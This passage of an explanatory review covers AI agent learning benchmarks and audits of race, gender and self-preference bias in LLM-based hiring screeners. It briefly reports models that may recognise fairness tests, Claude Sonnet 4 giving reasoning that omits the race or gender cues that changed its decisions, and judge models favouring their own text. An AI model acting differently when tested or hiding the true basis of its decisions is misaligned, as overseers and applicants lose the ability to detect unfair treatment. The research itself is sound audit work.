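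The continuous run's advantage is weaker evidence of learning, because that run kept the agent's files as well as its experience. An agent that restarts has to rebuild everything it had two hours earlier. To separate the effects of files and experience, the team could give a fresh agent the half-finished files without the history. If it did as well as the agent that had produced them, the advantage would come from the files.

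Another of their experiments does suggest that the history has some value. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored higher with a million-token context than with a 200,000-token one, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, even though both versions could keep files and notes. But a larger context also lets a model read more of a big code repository at once, so this gain may not come from remembering past attempts either.

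### Does learning speed double every three months?

The claim about learning speed comes from 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, averaging 6.9 points. The team defined learning speed as the points an agent gained in two hours. By this measure, GPT-5.5, from April 2026, learned about eight times as fast as GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025. That is about three doublings in 221 days, or one every 74 days or so. A line fitted to the two leading models at each date gives a slower rate, about one doubling every three months.

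Epoch found no evidence that the ability to learn had improved in models from roughly the same period. Both observations can be right. Choosing tasks with equal first scores removes only some of the advantage of prior knowledge, because a stronger programmer can fix an equally bad first version faster without being a better learner. The newer models turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, but this could reflect either better learning or greater skill from the start.

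The trend also covers only about seven months, and it can't continue for long on these tasks because an agent that starts at about 7 out of 100 can gain at most 93 points.

### Improving a piece of work and acquiring a skill

The two benchmarks differ most in what the agent brings to its next attempt.

| | EBR-bench in July | EdgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Kept between attempts | Notes and a shortened history | Notes, history and the work itself |
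| Feedback | Events in the game; the agent has to discover what scores | Its own tests, plus results from a hidden judge |
| Subject | One deliberately obscure game | Mostly fields with a large written record, such as software and mathematics |
| Reported result | Average of the last fifth of plays | Best score so far |

EdgeBench measures the quality of the work an agent produces, which can improve without the agent becoming more skilled, just as a programmer can spend a day improving one application without becoming a better programmer. EBR-bench comes closer to measuring whether the agent itself has improved, because the agent has to play a new game from the beginning each time and can use only what it has retained.

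In one EdgeBench run, a GPT-5.5 agent spent 12 hours trying to reconstruct the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave from the detectors' data, with mixed results. It submitted 224 versions, but only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The judge's scores for each part showed that the largest gap was in the speed and separation of the two black holes. The agent concentrated on that part and raised its score from 64 to 89 in about an hour. Later it made narrow corrections to one waveform. Its total score rose from 42.8 for the first scored version to 67 at the end.

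Finding the weakest part and working on it would help with any signal, but the narrow corrections probably fit only this one. One could measure how much the agent had learned by giving it a second gravitational wave and comparing its results with those of an agent that had never seen the first, but EdgeBench includes no such test.

The benchmark's eight games, which include NetHack and Wesnoth, are the closest match to EBR-bench, because every run is different and the agent can't just keep improving a single result. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both reached about 39 points on them after 12 hours. Reporting the average score of late games as well as the best score would show whether they were playing better or had just had more attempts. Outsiders can't yet fully investigate this or other questions, because ByteDance Seed (2026) has released only 51 of the 134 tasks, including 4 of the 39 scientific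 ones.

EdgeBench shows that agents can use many hours and detailed feedback to improve a piece of work, and that they do better when they can build on their earlier work. This is valuable in itself, because much paid work consists of such improvement. But EdgeBench doesn't show that an agent would start its next project better prepared. EBR-bench shows that the best agents can acquire some skill at an unfamiliar game in ten plays. Their weights don't change, so the skill exists in their notes and context, and Epoch has not tested whether it helps with a different game.

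The little evidence on whether improvements carry over to new games is discouraging. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) describes a study involving researchers from Amazon and two German universities, in which language models revised the harness around a game-playing agent. The revisions raised scores on the games used to develop them. On games held back for testing, the average gain was 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.4 to a gain of 7.4. An agent's notes differ from a harness but carry a similar risk, because a change that works on familiar games may depend on details that other games don't share.

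## Hiring audits: do models treat applicants differently by race and gender?

Unlike the games and projects in the previous section, hiring has no score that shows how well an agent did, because nobody knows for certain which applicants deserved an interview. Researchers therefore test for bias by changing only the applicant's apparent race or gender and checking whether the decision changes.

### What a name on a résumé signals

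Hiring audits come from labour economics. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés for *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Résumés with names common among white Americans received callbacks about 9.7% of the time, compared with about 6.5% for those with names common among Black Americans. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies, and still found a gap of roughly two percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapts their design by replacing the employers with language models.

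In a paired-résumé audit, the two applications in each pair differ only in the name. Most pairs get the same decision twice, so all the information is in the pairs that don't. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant succeeds, c is the number in which only the Black-named applicant does, and N is the total, then

callback gap = (b − c) / N

With 1,000 pairs, of which 50 go one way and 30 the other, the gap is two percentage points.

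A hiring audit that uses names to signal race measures the response to everything those names suggest, so it can't separate race from social class. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked ten people and four models what they inferred from the names in the audit. All of them identified the intended race every time, but their impressions of class followed race closely. Two of the models also judged that Hispanic names belonged to people born abroad in 70% and 100% of ratings, compared with at most 10% for the other names.

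### Fourteen models, one of them from 2023

Gao and colleagues took 6,006 entry-level job postings, matched to the large companies in the 2022 experiment, and built four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. Each model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The gender comparison was between men and women whose names suggested the same race, with 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models. The table shows nine of the 14 models. Positive gaps favour white or male applicants, and an asterisk marks gaps whose 95% interval excludes zero.

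| Model | Release | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
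| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60* | −0.67* |

GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-named applicants and four showed no clear gap, although two of the nine gaps disappear after a correction for testing so many models. On gender, ten of the 12 later models favoured women.

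A gap in percentage points is hard to interpret without the overall acceptance rate. Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5's gap was larger than the one in the 2022 field experiment, but GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of all applicants, rejecting roughly 8% of white-named and 10% of Black-named ones. In the 2004 experiment, few applicants heard back, so a gap of 3.2 points meant that applicants with white names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black names.

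GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the gender test, even though both tests used the same prompt and the same kind of profile. The paper does not explain this difference, which is a reason for caution about the model's race and gender gaps.

### Does a model's generation explain the reversal?

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes training on human feedback. In their account, GPT-3.5 reproduced the pro-white patterns in its training text, the next models overcorrected, and the latest are moving towards neutrality. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, had found a similar slight preference for women and non-white candidates, and also hypothesized that post-training was the cause.

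The explanation is plausible, but it relies on a single model to represent the whole earlier period, and another model from 2023 does not fit it. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) found that Claude 2 favoured people who were not white or not male. The effect was clear when the prompt stated race and gender, but much smaller when only a name suggested them, and in that case it was not statistically significant for Black people.

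GPT-3.5 also gave different results in different audits. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had it score about 361,000 résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each applicant's experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions instead of using pairs, so the groups were equally qualified on average.

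| Group | Score compared with white men | Chance of scoring at least 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 points |

About 35% of all applicants scored at least 80. The model mostly gave multiples of five, so an average loss of only 0.3 points could mean that six applicants in 100 each lost five points, and some of those would fall below the cutoff.

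GPT-3.5 favoured women when it gave scores and men when it answered yes or no. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two earlier résumé audits that shared a model version, yet one found extensive racial and gender bias and the other found neither. The form of the test evidently affects the result a great deal, and Gao and colleagues used only one form.

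An and colleagues later added four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. According to their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models favoured women and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. This result and Gao and colleagues' finding that no model since 2024 favours white applicants could both be true. Gao and colleagues reported one race gap for men and women together, and a penalty for Black men can cancel out in that figure if Black women gain as much. They could check this by splitting their existing results by gender.

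The evidence for the last step of the explanation, the move towards neutrality, comes from OpenAI's models. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, still favoured Black applicants by 1.6 points. Two Llama models released four months apart had gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points, so size or some other difference may matter more than release date. A better test would give the same résumés to one model before and after post-training, which is possible when a developer has published both versions.

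### Why an instruction to be fair can stop working

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried to reduce bias by telling the model not to discriminate. They used four instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In a simple test, all four brought the racial gap close to zero.

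The researchers then added to the prompt the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white ones. The gap in Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points. The commercial models showed no measurable gap when they had to reason before deciding, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gender gaps followed the same pattern, favouring women, but were generally smaller.

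Meta's page contained phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have caused the preference. Karvonen and Marks removed these phrases, but the gaps stayed about the same. Why a company description has this effect remains unclear.

For 63 résumés, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who checked these explanations one by one would not notice the problem.

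Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal calculations. As a model reads, it represents the text at each layer as a long list of numbers, v. They averaged these lists separately for white-associated and Black-associated inputs, and the difference between the averages gave them a direction, u, along which the model represents race. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups on that direction. Then they replaced v with

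v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Here v·u is the position of v along the direction. If white-associated inputs average 3 and Black-associated inputs average 1, then b is 2, and the edit moves every applicant's position to 2. This leaves the model much less information about race to use. The team did the same for gender.

This method cut the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. It also worked when the résumé had no revealing name and the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college, which simple anonymisation would leave in place. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer who rents a closed model would depend on the provider to apply it.

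Newer models look better, at least in simple tests. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction. The closest thing to a racial effect in hiring was an advantage for Black applicants of about 0.05 on a five-point scale.

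A model might treat applicants equally only because it detects a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran submitted one application under four names of different races, the models ranked all four equal every time. When asked later what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. However, they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may just reflect identical qualifications. The more informative test mixed applicants of different quality. In that test, the models mentioned fairness testing only 2% of the time, and the results still showed no racial penalty in hiring.

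These prompts were minimal, though, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias until they added company details. Nobody has yet shown that the newest models remain unbiased when prompts are as detailed as a real employer's.

### AgentFairBench and the noise between runs

Morla and colleagues wanted to measure the decisions agents make about applicants rather than what they write about them. Their benchmark covers hiring, lending and medical triage, and presents each profile under names associated with white, Black and Hispanic men and women. They collected 7,909 decisions from three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B. Some prompts asked for an immediate decision, while others asked the model to reason first, to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or to say whether it needed more information.

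Their most useful result is a correction to the statistics. Because a model's scores vary from run to run, some spread between groups is inevitable. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 4 points and the model has no bias at all. For normally distributed noise, the average difference between two runs is 1.128 standard deviations, and the average distance between the highest and lowest of six runs is 2.534:

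two runs: 1.128 × 4 ≈ 4.5 points

six groups: 2.534 × 4 ≈ 10 points

Even without bias, the spread across six groups would be about 2.25 times the difference between two runs, because it is measured between the extremes of six numbers instead of two. With ten groups, the ratio would be 2.73. A researcher who divides one by the other may therefore conclude wrongly that bias is more than twice as large as noise. Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier draft of their paper, which reported a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity.

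The spread across the six groups should be compared with the spread across six repeated runs. Where the team could estimate this noise reliably, the median ratio of group spread to noise was 0.88, so the groups differed no more than repeated runs would. The spread clearly exceeded the noise in two cases, both with Llama, but no group was consistently ahead or behind.

A bias too small to widen the spread can still consistently disadvantage the same group. To test for this, the team shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled group averages were as far apart as the real ones. If names make no difference, the real averages should be about as far apart as the shuffled ones. In four of 34 combinations of model, field and prompt, they were farther apart than expected by chance, even after correction for the number of tests.

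All four significant results were in hiring, and in each of them white men had the lowest average, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. The group effect was at most about a third as large as the variation between runs. In another result, which narrowly missed significance, Black men had the lowest average by a wider margin, 4.5 points, so the direction of any bias is not settled.

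Although these effects were small, one combination would have triggered the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law that flags any group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Claude Sonnet advanced white men 50% of the time and Black women 64.6%, a ratio of 0.77. Each rate comes from 24 profiles run twice, so the gap is 24 acceptances against 31, and a few different answers would have removed it.

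No agent in the benchmark carries out an action, although the subtitle is about whether agents discriminate when they act. Each decision is a single reply from a model. Models could request more information but never received any, because the harness did not run tools. Morla and colleagues found no sign that asking for more deliberation increased bias, but they could not test whether small preferences build up as an agent searches for candidates, reads about them, ranks them and writes to some.

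### How an average near zero can hide unequal treatment

A model can have a small average gap because it treats applicants alike or because its errors in both directions cancel out. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-oss-120b had a racial gap of only 0.16 points, but its decisions differed within 2,803 of the 24,024 pairs (11.7%), favoring white-named and Black-named applicants almost equally often. Gao and colleagues assumed that the models would repeat their answers at temperature zero, which is often untrue, and did not submit the same résumé twice. Some of those differences may therefore be noise, though an applicant could still lose an interview because of them.

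Opposite effects on subgroups can also cancel out. In An and colleagues' study, Black applicants as a whole scored only 0.07 points below white applicants, because the bonus for Black women nearly offset the penalty for Black men.

The order of the applications can matter far more than the names. In *Fragile preferences*, when GPT-4o-mini compared a man and a woman, it chose the woman 54.8% of the time, but it chose whichever candidate was in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. A careful audit cancels out this effect by randomising the order, but the effect remains for an employer who always lists applicants alphabetically or by date. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that order still significantly changed which of two résumés a model picked.

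A model that treats groups equally may still select poorly. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of candidates for *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate 96% of the time, but many models did worse. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models often picked one when they should have declined to choose, and for some jobs several models favoured Black or female candidates.

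Most audits test race and gender because names signal both. Age and disability are harder to convey. Neither Morla and colleagues nor Karvonen and Marks tested them, and Gao and colleagues gave both applicants in a pair the same age. The limited evidence is concerning, since Tamkin and colleagues found Claude 2 less favourable to people over 60. On caste, Roy and colleagues found little or no bias against Indian surnames associated with protected castes, but they cite another study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often.

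Bias can also enter before the generative model reads anything. Many systems first search a pool of résumés with an embedding model, which turns each text into numbers so that software can find the closest matches to a job description. If the search leaves an applicant out, the agent can't consider them, even if it chooses fairly among the résumés it receives. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports that embedding models preferred white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. These figures measure how often a preference appeared, not how large it was.

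The damage grows when many employers use one model. If ten employers each accept 30% of applicants and decide independently, an applicant has a 2.8% chance of being rejected by all ten (0.7¹⁰). If they all use the same model with the same instructions, and it always gives the same answer, all ten reject the same 70% of applicants. Each employer accepts 30% in both cases, so an audit of any single employer would miss the difference. Real employers want different things, so the actual share of applicants rejected by all ten is somewhere in between. Human review offers only partial protection, because experiments show that recruiters' decisions shift towards biased recommendations.

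### What the law requires, and the case against Workday

US discrimination law applies to hiring decisions whether or not software helped to make them. New York City's Local Law 144 also requires an annual bias audit and the publication of selection ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that penalties under the law reach $1,500 a day per violation. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires formal assessment and continued monitoring.

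Selection ratios are a coarse measure. GPT-3.5 accepted roughly 90% of Black-named applicants and 92% of white-named applicants, a ratio of 0.98. It would easily pass the four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold at 0.8, even though the sample of 24,024 pairs is large enough to rule out chance as the cause of the gap.

The main test in court is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company in 2023, alleging that its algorithms discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). By September the plaintiffs were seeking to proceed as a class action, which BIN 1230 describes as a test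 of whether AI hiring companies can be held responsible (*Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. In one, Workday opposes the proposed classes, which could include millions of applicants. In the other, it asks the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people with age claims, which the court had provisionally approved in May 2025. Workday argues that it only supplies software and made none of the hiring decisions. It also argues that its three disputed features differ, that each customer configures them separately, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age group.

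More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so the ruling will affect many employers besides Workday. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone. Audits of general-purpose models can't answer that question because they did not test Workday's features. They help least with the age claims, since most never varied the applicant's age.

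## Biases that agents add: favouring machine-written text and forming stereotypes from experience

The audits in the previous section looked mainly for prejudices that a model could have picked up from human writing. An agent can also treat people unequally because of the task it is doing. A model that screens applications may prefer those written by a model, and a model that learns from its own hiring decisions may exclude a group from a job after one or two results.

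### Judging its own writing

Many applicants now use language models to write their résumés, and many employers use the same models to read them. Xu, Li and Jiang, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether a model favours text it wrote itself. They took 2,245 résumés that real job seekers had written before language models were widely used, removed the opening summary from each, and had a model write a new one of 30 to 80 words based on the rest. The same model then compared the two summaries, shown in random order and without the rest of the résumé, and picked the stronger candidate.

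Their measure of self-preference is a difference between two rates:

self-preference = P(model picks its own summary) − P(model picks the person's)

A value of 82% therefore means the model picked its own summary 91% of the time and the person's 9% of the time. The table gives results for six of the nine models. The last column comes from a second experiment in which the model edited the person's summary instead of writing a new one.

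| Model | Unadjusted | Adjusted for quality | Adjusted, model only edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 82% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96% | 78% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 68% | 54% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93% | 67% | 63% |

The other three models were small. Mistral 7B had an adjusted self-preference of 28%, Llama 3.2 3B had 12%, and Llama 3.2 1B had none.

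The team also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, five candidates appeared twice, once with their own summary and once with a summary written by the screening model, and the model chose four of the ten. Xu and colleagues report that applicants who used the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in sales and accounting. This wording probably understates the effect, because their chart plots the AI percentage minus the human percentage. If these are shares of the shortlist, a 60-point gap means that machine-written summaries took 80% of the places, four times as many as the others.

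### How much of the preference is for better writing?

A screener should prefer a clearer summary whoever wrote it, so the result depends on how well the study held quality constant. The adjusted figures come from a regression that estimates how much the odds of selection rise when the model wrote the summary itself, controlling for length, long words, tone, pronouns, other features of style, and how closely the summary matches the rest of the résumé. With these controls, GPT-4o's odds of choosing its own summary were still about ten to one.

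None of these controls measures how many relevant facts a summary contains. In one of the study's sample pairs, the applicant wrote that they wanted a customer service job and described themselves as friendly and analytical. GPT-4o's version listed a degree, two languages, office software and four previous jobs. A screener that sees only the summaries has good reason to choose GPT-4o's. The applicant had less need to repeat those facts, since an employer would normally read the whole résumé.

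The editing experiment is a better control, because the model had to keep the experience and qualifications as the candidate had described them. Self-preference was lower for all six models, and GPT-4o's fell from 82% to 49%. Missing facts therefore probably explain part of the main result. The remaining self-preference is still large, though some of it may be a reasonable preference for text without typing errors.

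Xu and colleagues also paid 18 people to judge 30 pairs of summaries each. The three models tested here kept choosing their own summaries even where the human judges preferred the applicant's. This is the most direct evidence that quality alone doesn't explain the models' preference, although the sample is small and people can disagree about which summary is better.

It is much less clear whether the models favour their own text. When GPT-4o compared its own summaries with DeepSeek-V3's, it picked DeepSeek's about 70% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text over that of both rivals, by 12% and 16% after adjustment, but Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference either way. Relative to the human judgements, no model had a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's. A general preference for machine-written prose explains these results at least as well as self-preference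 does. Having each model choose between a person's summary and a different model's would help separate the two explanations, but in this experiment one of the two summaries was always the judge's own.

Applicants who write without AI are at a disadvantage under either explanation. The difference matters more to applicants who use AI, because it determines whether they need the same model as the employer or can use any good one.

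All these models are old now, but there is some evidence that newer ones have the same weakness. In Hong's November 2026 tests on Epoch AI's own work, recent models preferred their own output to better human work. The same preference could distort benchmarks such as ShellBench, where one of the tested models did most of the grading.

### Two remedies, one of which may work by adding noise

Xu and colleagues suggest that models favour their own text because they can recognise it. They cite earlier research in which models that were better at identifying their own writing also favoured it more, but they did not measure recognition in the hiring experiment. A simpler possible explanation is that a model rates text highly when it assigns the wording a high probability, as it usually does with its own writing. It could do this without recognising who wrote the text.

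They tried two remedies. In the first, they told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. In the second, they added two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and took the majority vote of all three models.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

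The Robert H. Smith School of Business's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026) says that these strategies cut the bias by more than half. The vote did so for all three models, but the instruction did so only for Llama.

The vote also has a possible drawback. Suppose the two small models can't tell good summaries from bad ones and choose at random. The panel then agrees with GPT-4o whenever at least one of them happens to, which is 75% of the time. It picks GPT-4o's own summary with probability

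0.91 × 0.75 + 0.09 × 0.25 ≈ 0.705

and self-preference falls from 82% to 41%. Two coin tosses would thus halve the bias, but they would also halve the large model's advantage in picking the better of two candidates. The actual reductions were larger than this, so the small models contributed something more than noise. An employer would still need to check that the panel can recognise a stronger applicant.

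### A hiring game in Toma City

Another kind of bias, unlike self-preference, appears only after an agent has made some decisions and seen the results. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted an experiment that the psychologists Bai, Griffiths and Fiske had run on people.

The model plays a hiring consultant in the fictional Toma City, whose residents come from four villages called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it sees one vacancy and one new applicant from each village. It hires one applicant, is told immediately whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if so. The 20 jobs fall into four categories, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors, for example, are high on both, and janitors are low on both. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in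 every job, but the model isn't told this.

To measure how far the model sorted the villages into different work, the team used a stratification index. If pⱼ is the share of a village's hires that went to job category j, the index for one run is

2 − average over villages of (−Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ)

The index is 0 if every village's hires are spread evenly over the four categories and 2 if each village's hires all fall in one category. If 70% of each village's hires went to one category and 10% to each of the others, the index would be 0.64. Random hiring gives about 0.25, because about ten hires per village rarely divide evenly.

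People scored 0.84 on average and the models 1.39. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 1.83, close to complete segregation. Within a model family, newer and larger models tended to stratify more than their predecessors, even though newer models do better on standard bias tests. Wu and colleagues think that better models draw sharper conclusions from past outcomes, which helps with most tasks but increases stratification in this one. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) also reports that stereotypes emerge in multi-agent systems.

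### How one bad result can exclude a group

The underlying problem is the balance between exploration, which means trying options to learn about them, and exploitation, which means choosing whatever has worked best so far. Suppose an agent always hires from the village with the best success rate in that job:

| Vacancy for a doctor | Hired | Result | Aima record | Tufa record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
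| 1st | Aima | Failure | 0 of 1 | none |
| 2nd | Tufa | Success | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 3rd | Tufa | Success | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 11th | Tufa | Failure | 0 of 1 | 9 of 10 |

After ten Tufa doctors, the agent has a good estimate of their success rate, 90%. Its estimate for the Aima is 0%, which is badly wrong, and it will stay at 0% because the agent never hires another Aima doctor. Even when a Tufa doctor fails, the agent keeps hiring Tufa doctors, since 90% is still better than 0%.

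An agent can exclude villages without seeing a failure. If the first doctor is a Tufa and succeeds, an agent that keeps choosing the village that worked may never try the other three. With a 90% success rate, this should happen more often than exclusion after a failure.

The agent also loses nothing by behaving this way, because all four villages are equally good and it earns about 0.9 points per round whichever it favours. The harm falls entirely on the excluded applicants, so an employer who checked only the quality of hires would see no problem.

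Wu and colleagues tried to show that the same habit also leads to wrong conclusions when groups do differ. They gave each village a success rate of 90% in its best job category, and 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. After the hiring rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best village for a job only 26% of the time, about as often as by guessing, and 80 rounds helped no more than 40. The test was too hard to support much of a conclusion, because even an ideal statistical method would have done little better. Forty hires spread evenly over 16 combinations of village and category is 2.5 per combination, and reliably telling a 90% success rate from a 75% one takes about 100 hires of each.

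The game also gives the model almost no information about applicants except their village. Real applicants come with qualifications, and real employers may wait months to learn whether a hire was good. In a different task, resettling refugees in Canadian cities, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape, which should be irrelevant, still lowered it by 0.42, so part of the improvement seems to come simply from having more details to consider.

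The team also replaced the villages with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used jobs stereotypically associated with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 1.21 and 1.52. This time the groups ended up in much the same jobs from run to run, which suggests the bias came more from associations learned in training than from experience in the game.

In these experiments, the whole hiring record stayed in the model's context. Persistent memory could make the problem worse. If a harness saves the lesson "Aimas make poor doctors" but drops the record behind it, the model starts a later task with the stereotype and without the information that it is based on one person. Repeatedly rewriting stored lessons, which reduced accuracy in the puzzle experiments described earlier, carries this risk.

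### Paying for variety

Telling the models to be fair, giving them egalitarian values or describing the city as one that values diversity reduced stratification only somewhat. A bonus for variety worked far better. For each hire, the model earned an extra

1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from that village in that job category)

The first Aima hired in a category earns a full extra point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. If the model has already hired three Tufas and no Aimas, choosing an Aima is worth 0.75 points more. The model has no other good reason to prefer either village, so the bonus should determine its choice. With this bonus, nearly all the models scored below both the random baseline and people who had the same bonus, with Gemini the exception.

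This is good evidence that the models can avoid stratifying when their objective rewards it. But the bonus has problems as a policy. Wu and colleagues found that it lowers the success rate when groups really do suit different jobs, and an American employer who rewarded hires by ethnic group would risk breaking the discrimination laws that the bonus is meant to serve. A bonus for trying applicants with unfamiliar backgrounds, such as an unusual degree or career path, might encourage exploration without considering ethnicity, but the experiment did not include one.

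### Assigned identities

Developers often give a model a role, such as "you are a doctor", to set its tone or expertise. Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, tested whether roles unrelated to a task change how well an agent performs it. They gave three models 23 identities based on gender, race or origin, religion and profession, and ran the models on five benchmarks.

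The largest drop was in a card game, where DeepSeek-V3 fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when told that it was from Africa. This looks like a racist stereotype, but the other results show a less clear pattern. Among the race and origin identities, Qwen3-235B did worst at the card game as a White person, falling from 61.7 to 37.9. GPT-4o-mini got worse at the game under all six of these identities.

The baseline may explain some of this. It had no role at all, so the comparison mixes the effect of being told "you are Asian" with the effect of being given any role. A neutral role would have separated the two. Cao and colleagues also read stereotypes into GPT-4o-mini's results on household tasks, where it did worse as a man (about 46%) and better as a woman (about 56%). Every reported race and origin score on that benchmark is an even number, which suggests about 50 tasks, so the gap would be only five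 tasks. The paper gives no margins of error.

The study shows that an irrelevant line in a prompt can greatly change an agent's performance on some tasks, but it is weaker evidence about which groups are disadvantaged.

### 506 everyday decisions

A personal agent makes many small choices that no hiring audit would cover. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) started with a US government survey of how Americans spend their time. They used GPT-5.4 to turn the activities into short dilemmas with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then played 20 invented people from each of several groups, which differed by race, gender identity or political ideology. Each person had a name, background and personality, and the model chose an option for each of them.

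The team measured the gap between the groups that chose an option most and least often. If 16 of 20 people in one group call the nurse and 6 of 20 in another do, the gap is 50 percentage points. They found 506 dilemmas with a statistically significant gap, covering all 17 of the survey's main categories.

The team was searching for biased cases, so the figure of 506 is not a rate. It tested 804 combinations of activity and type of group, and if a dilemma showed no significant gap, GPT-5.4 could write a new one up to three times. With four attempts at a 5% false-positive rate, chance alone would produce a significant result in up to 18.5% of combinations (1 − 0.95⁴), or about 150 of the 804. Most of the 506 are therefore probably real effects, but a substantial minority may not be.

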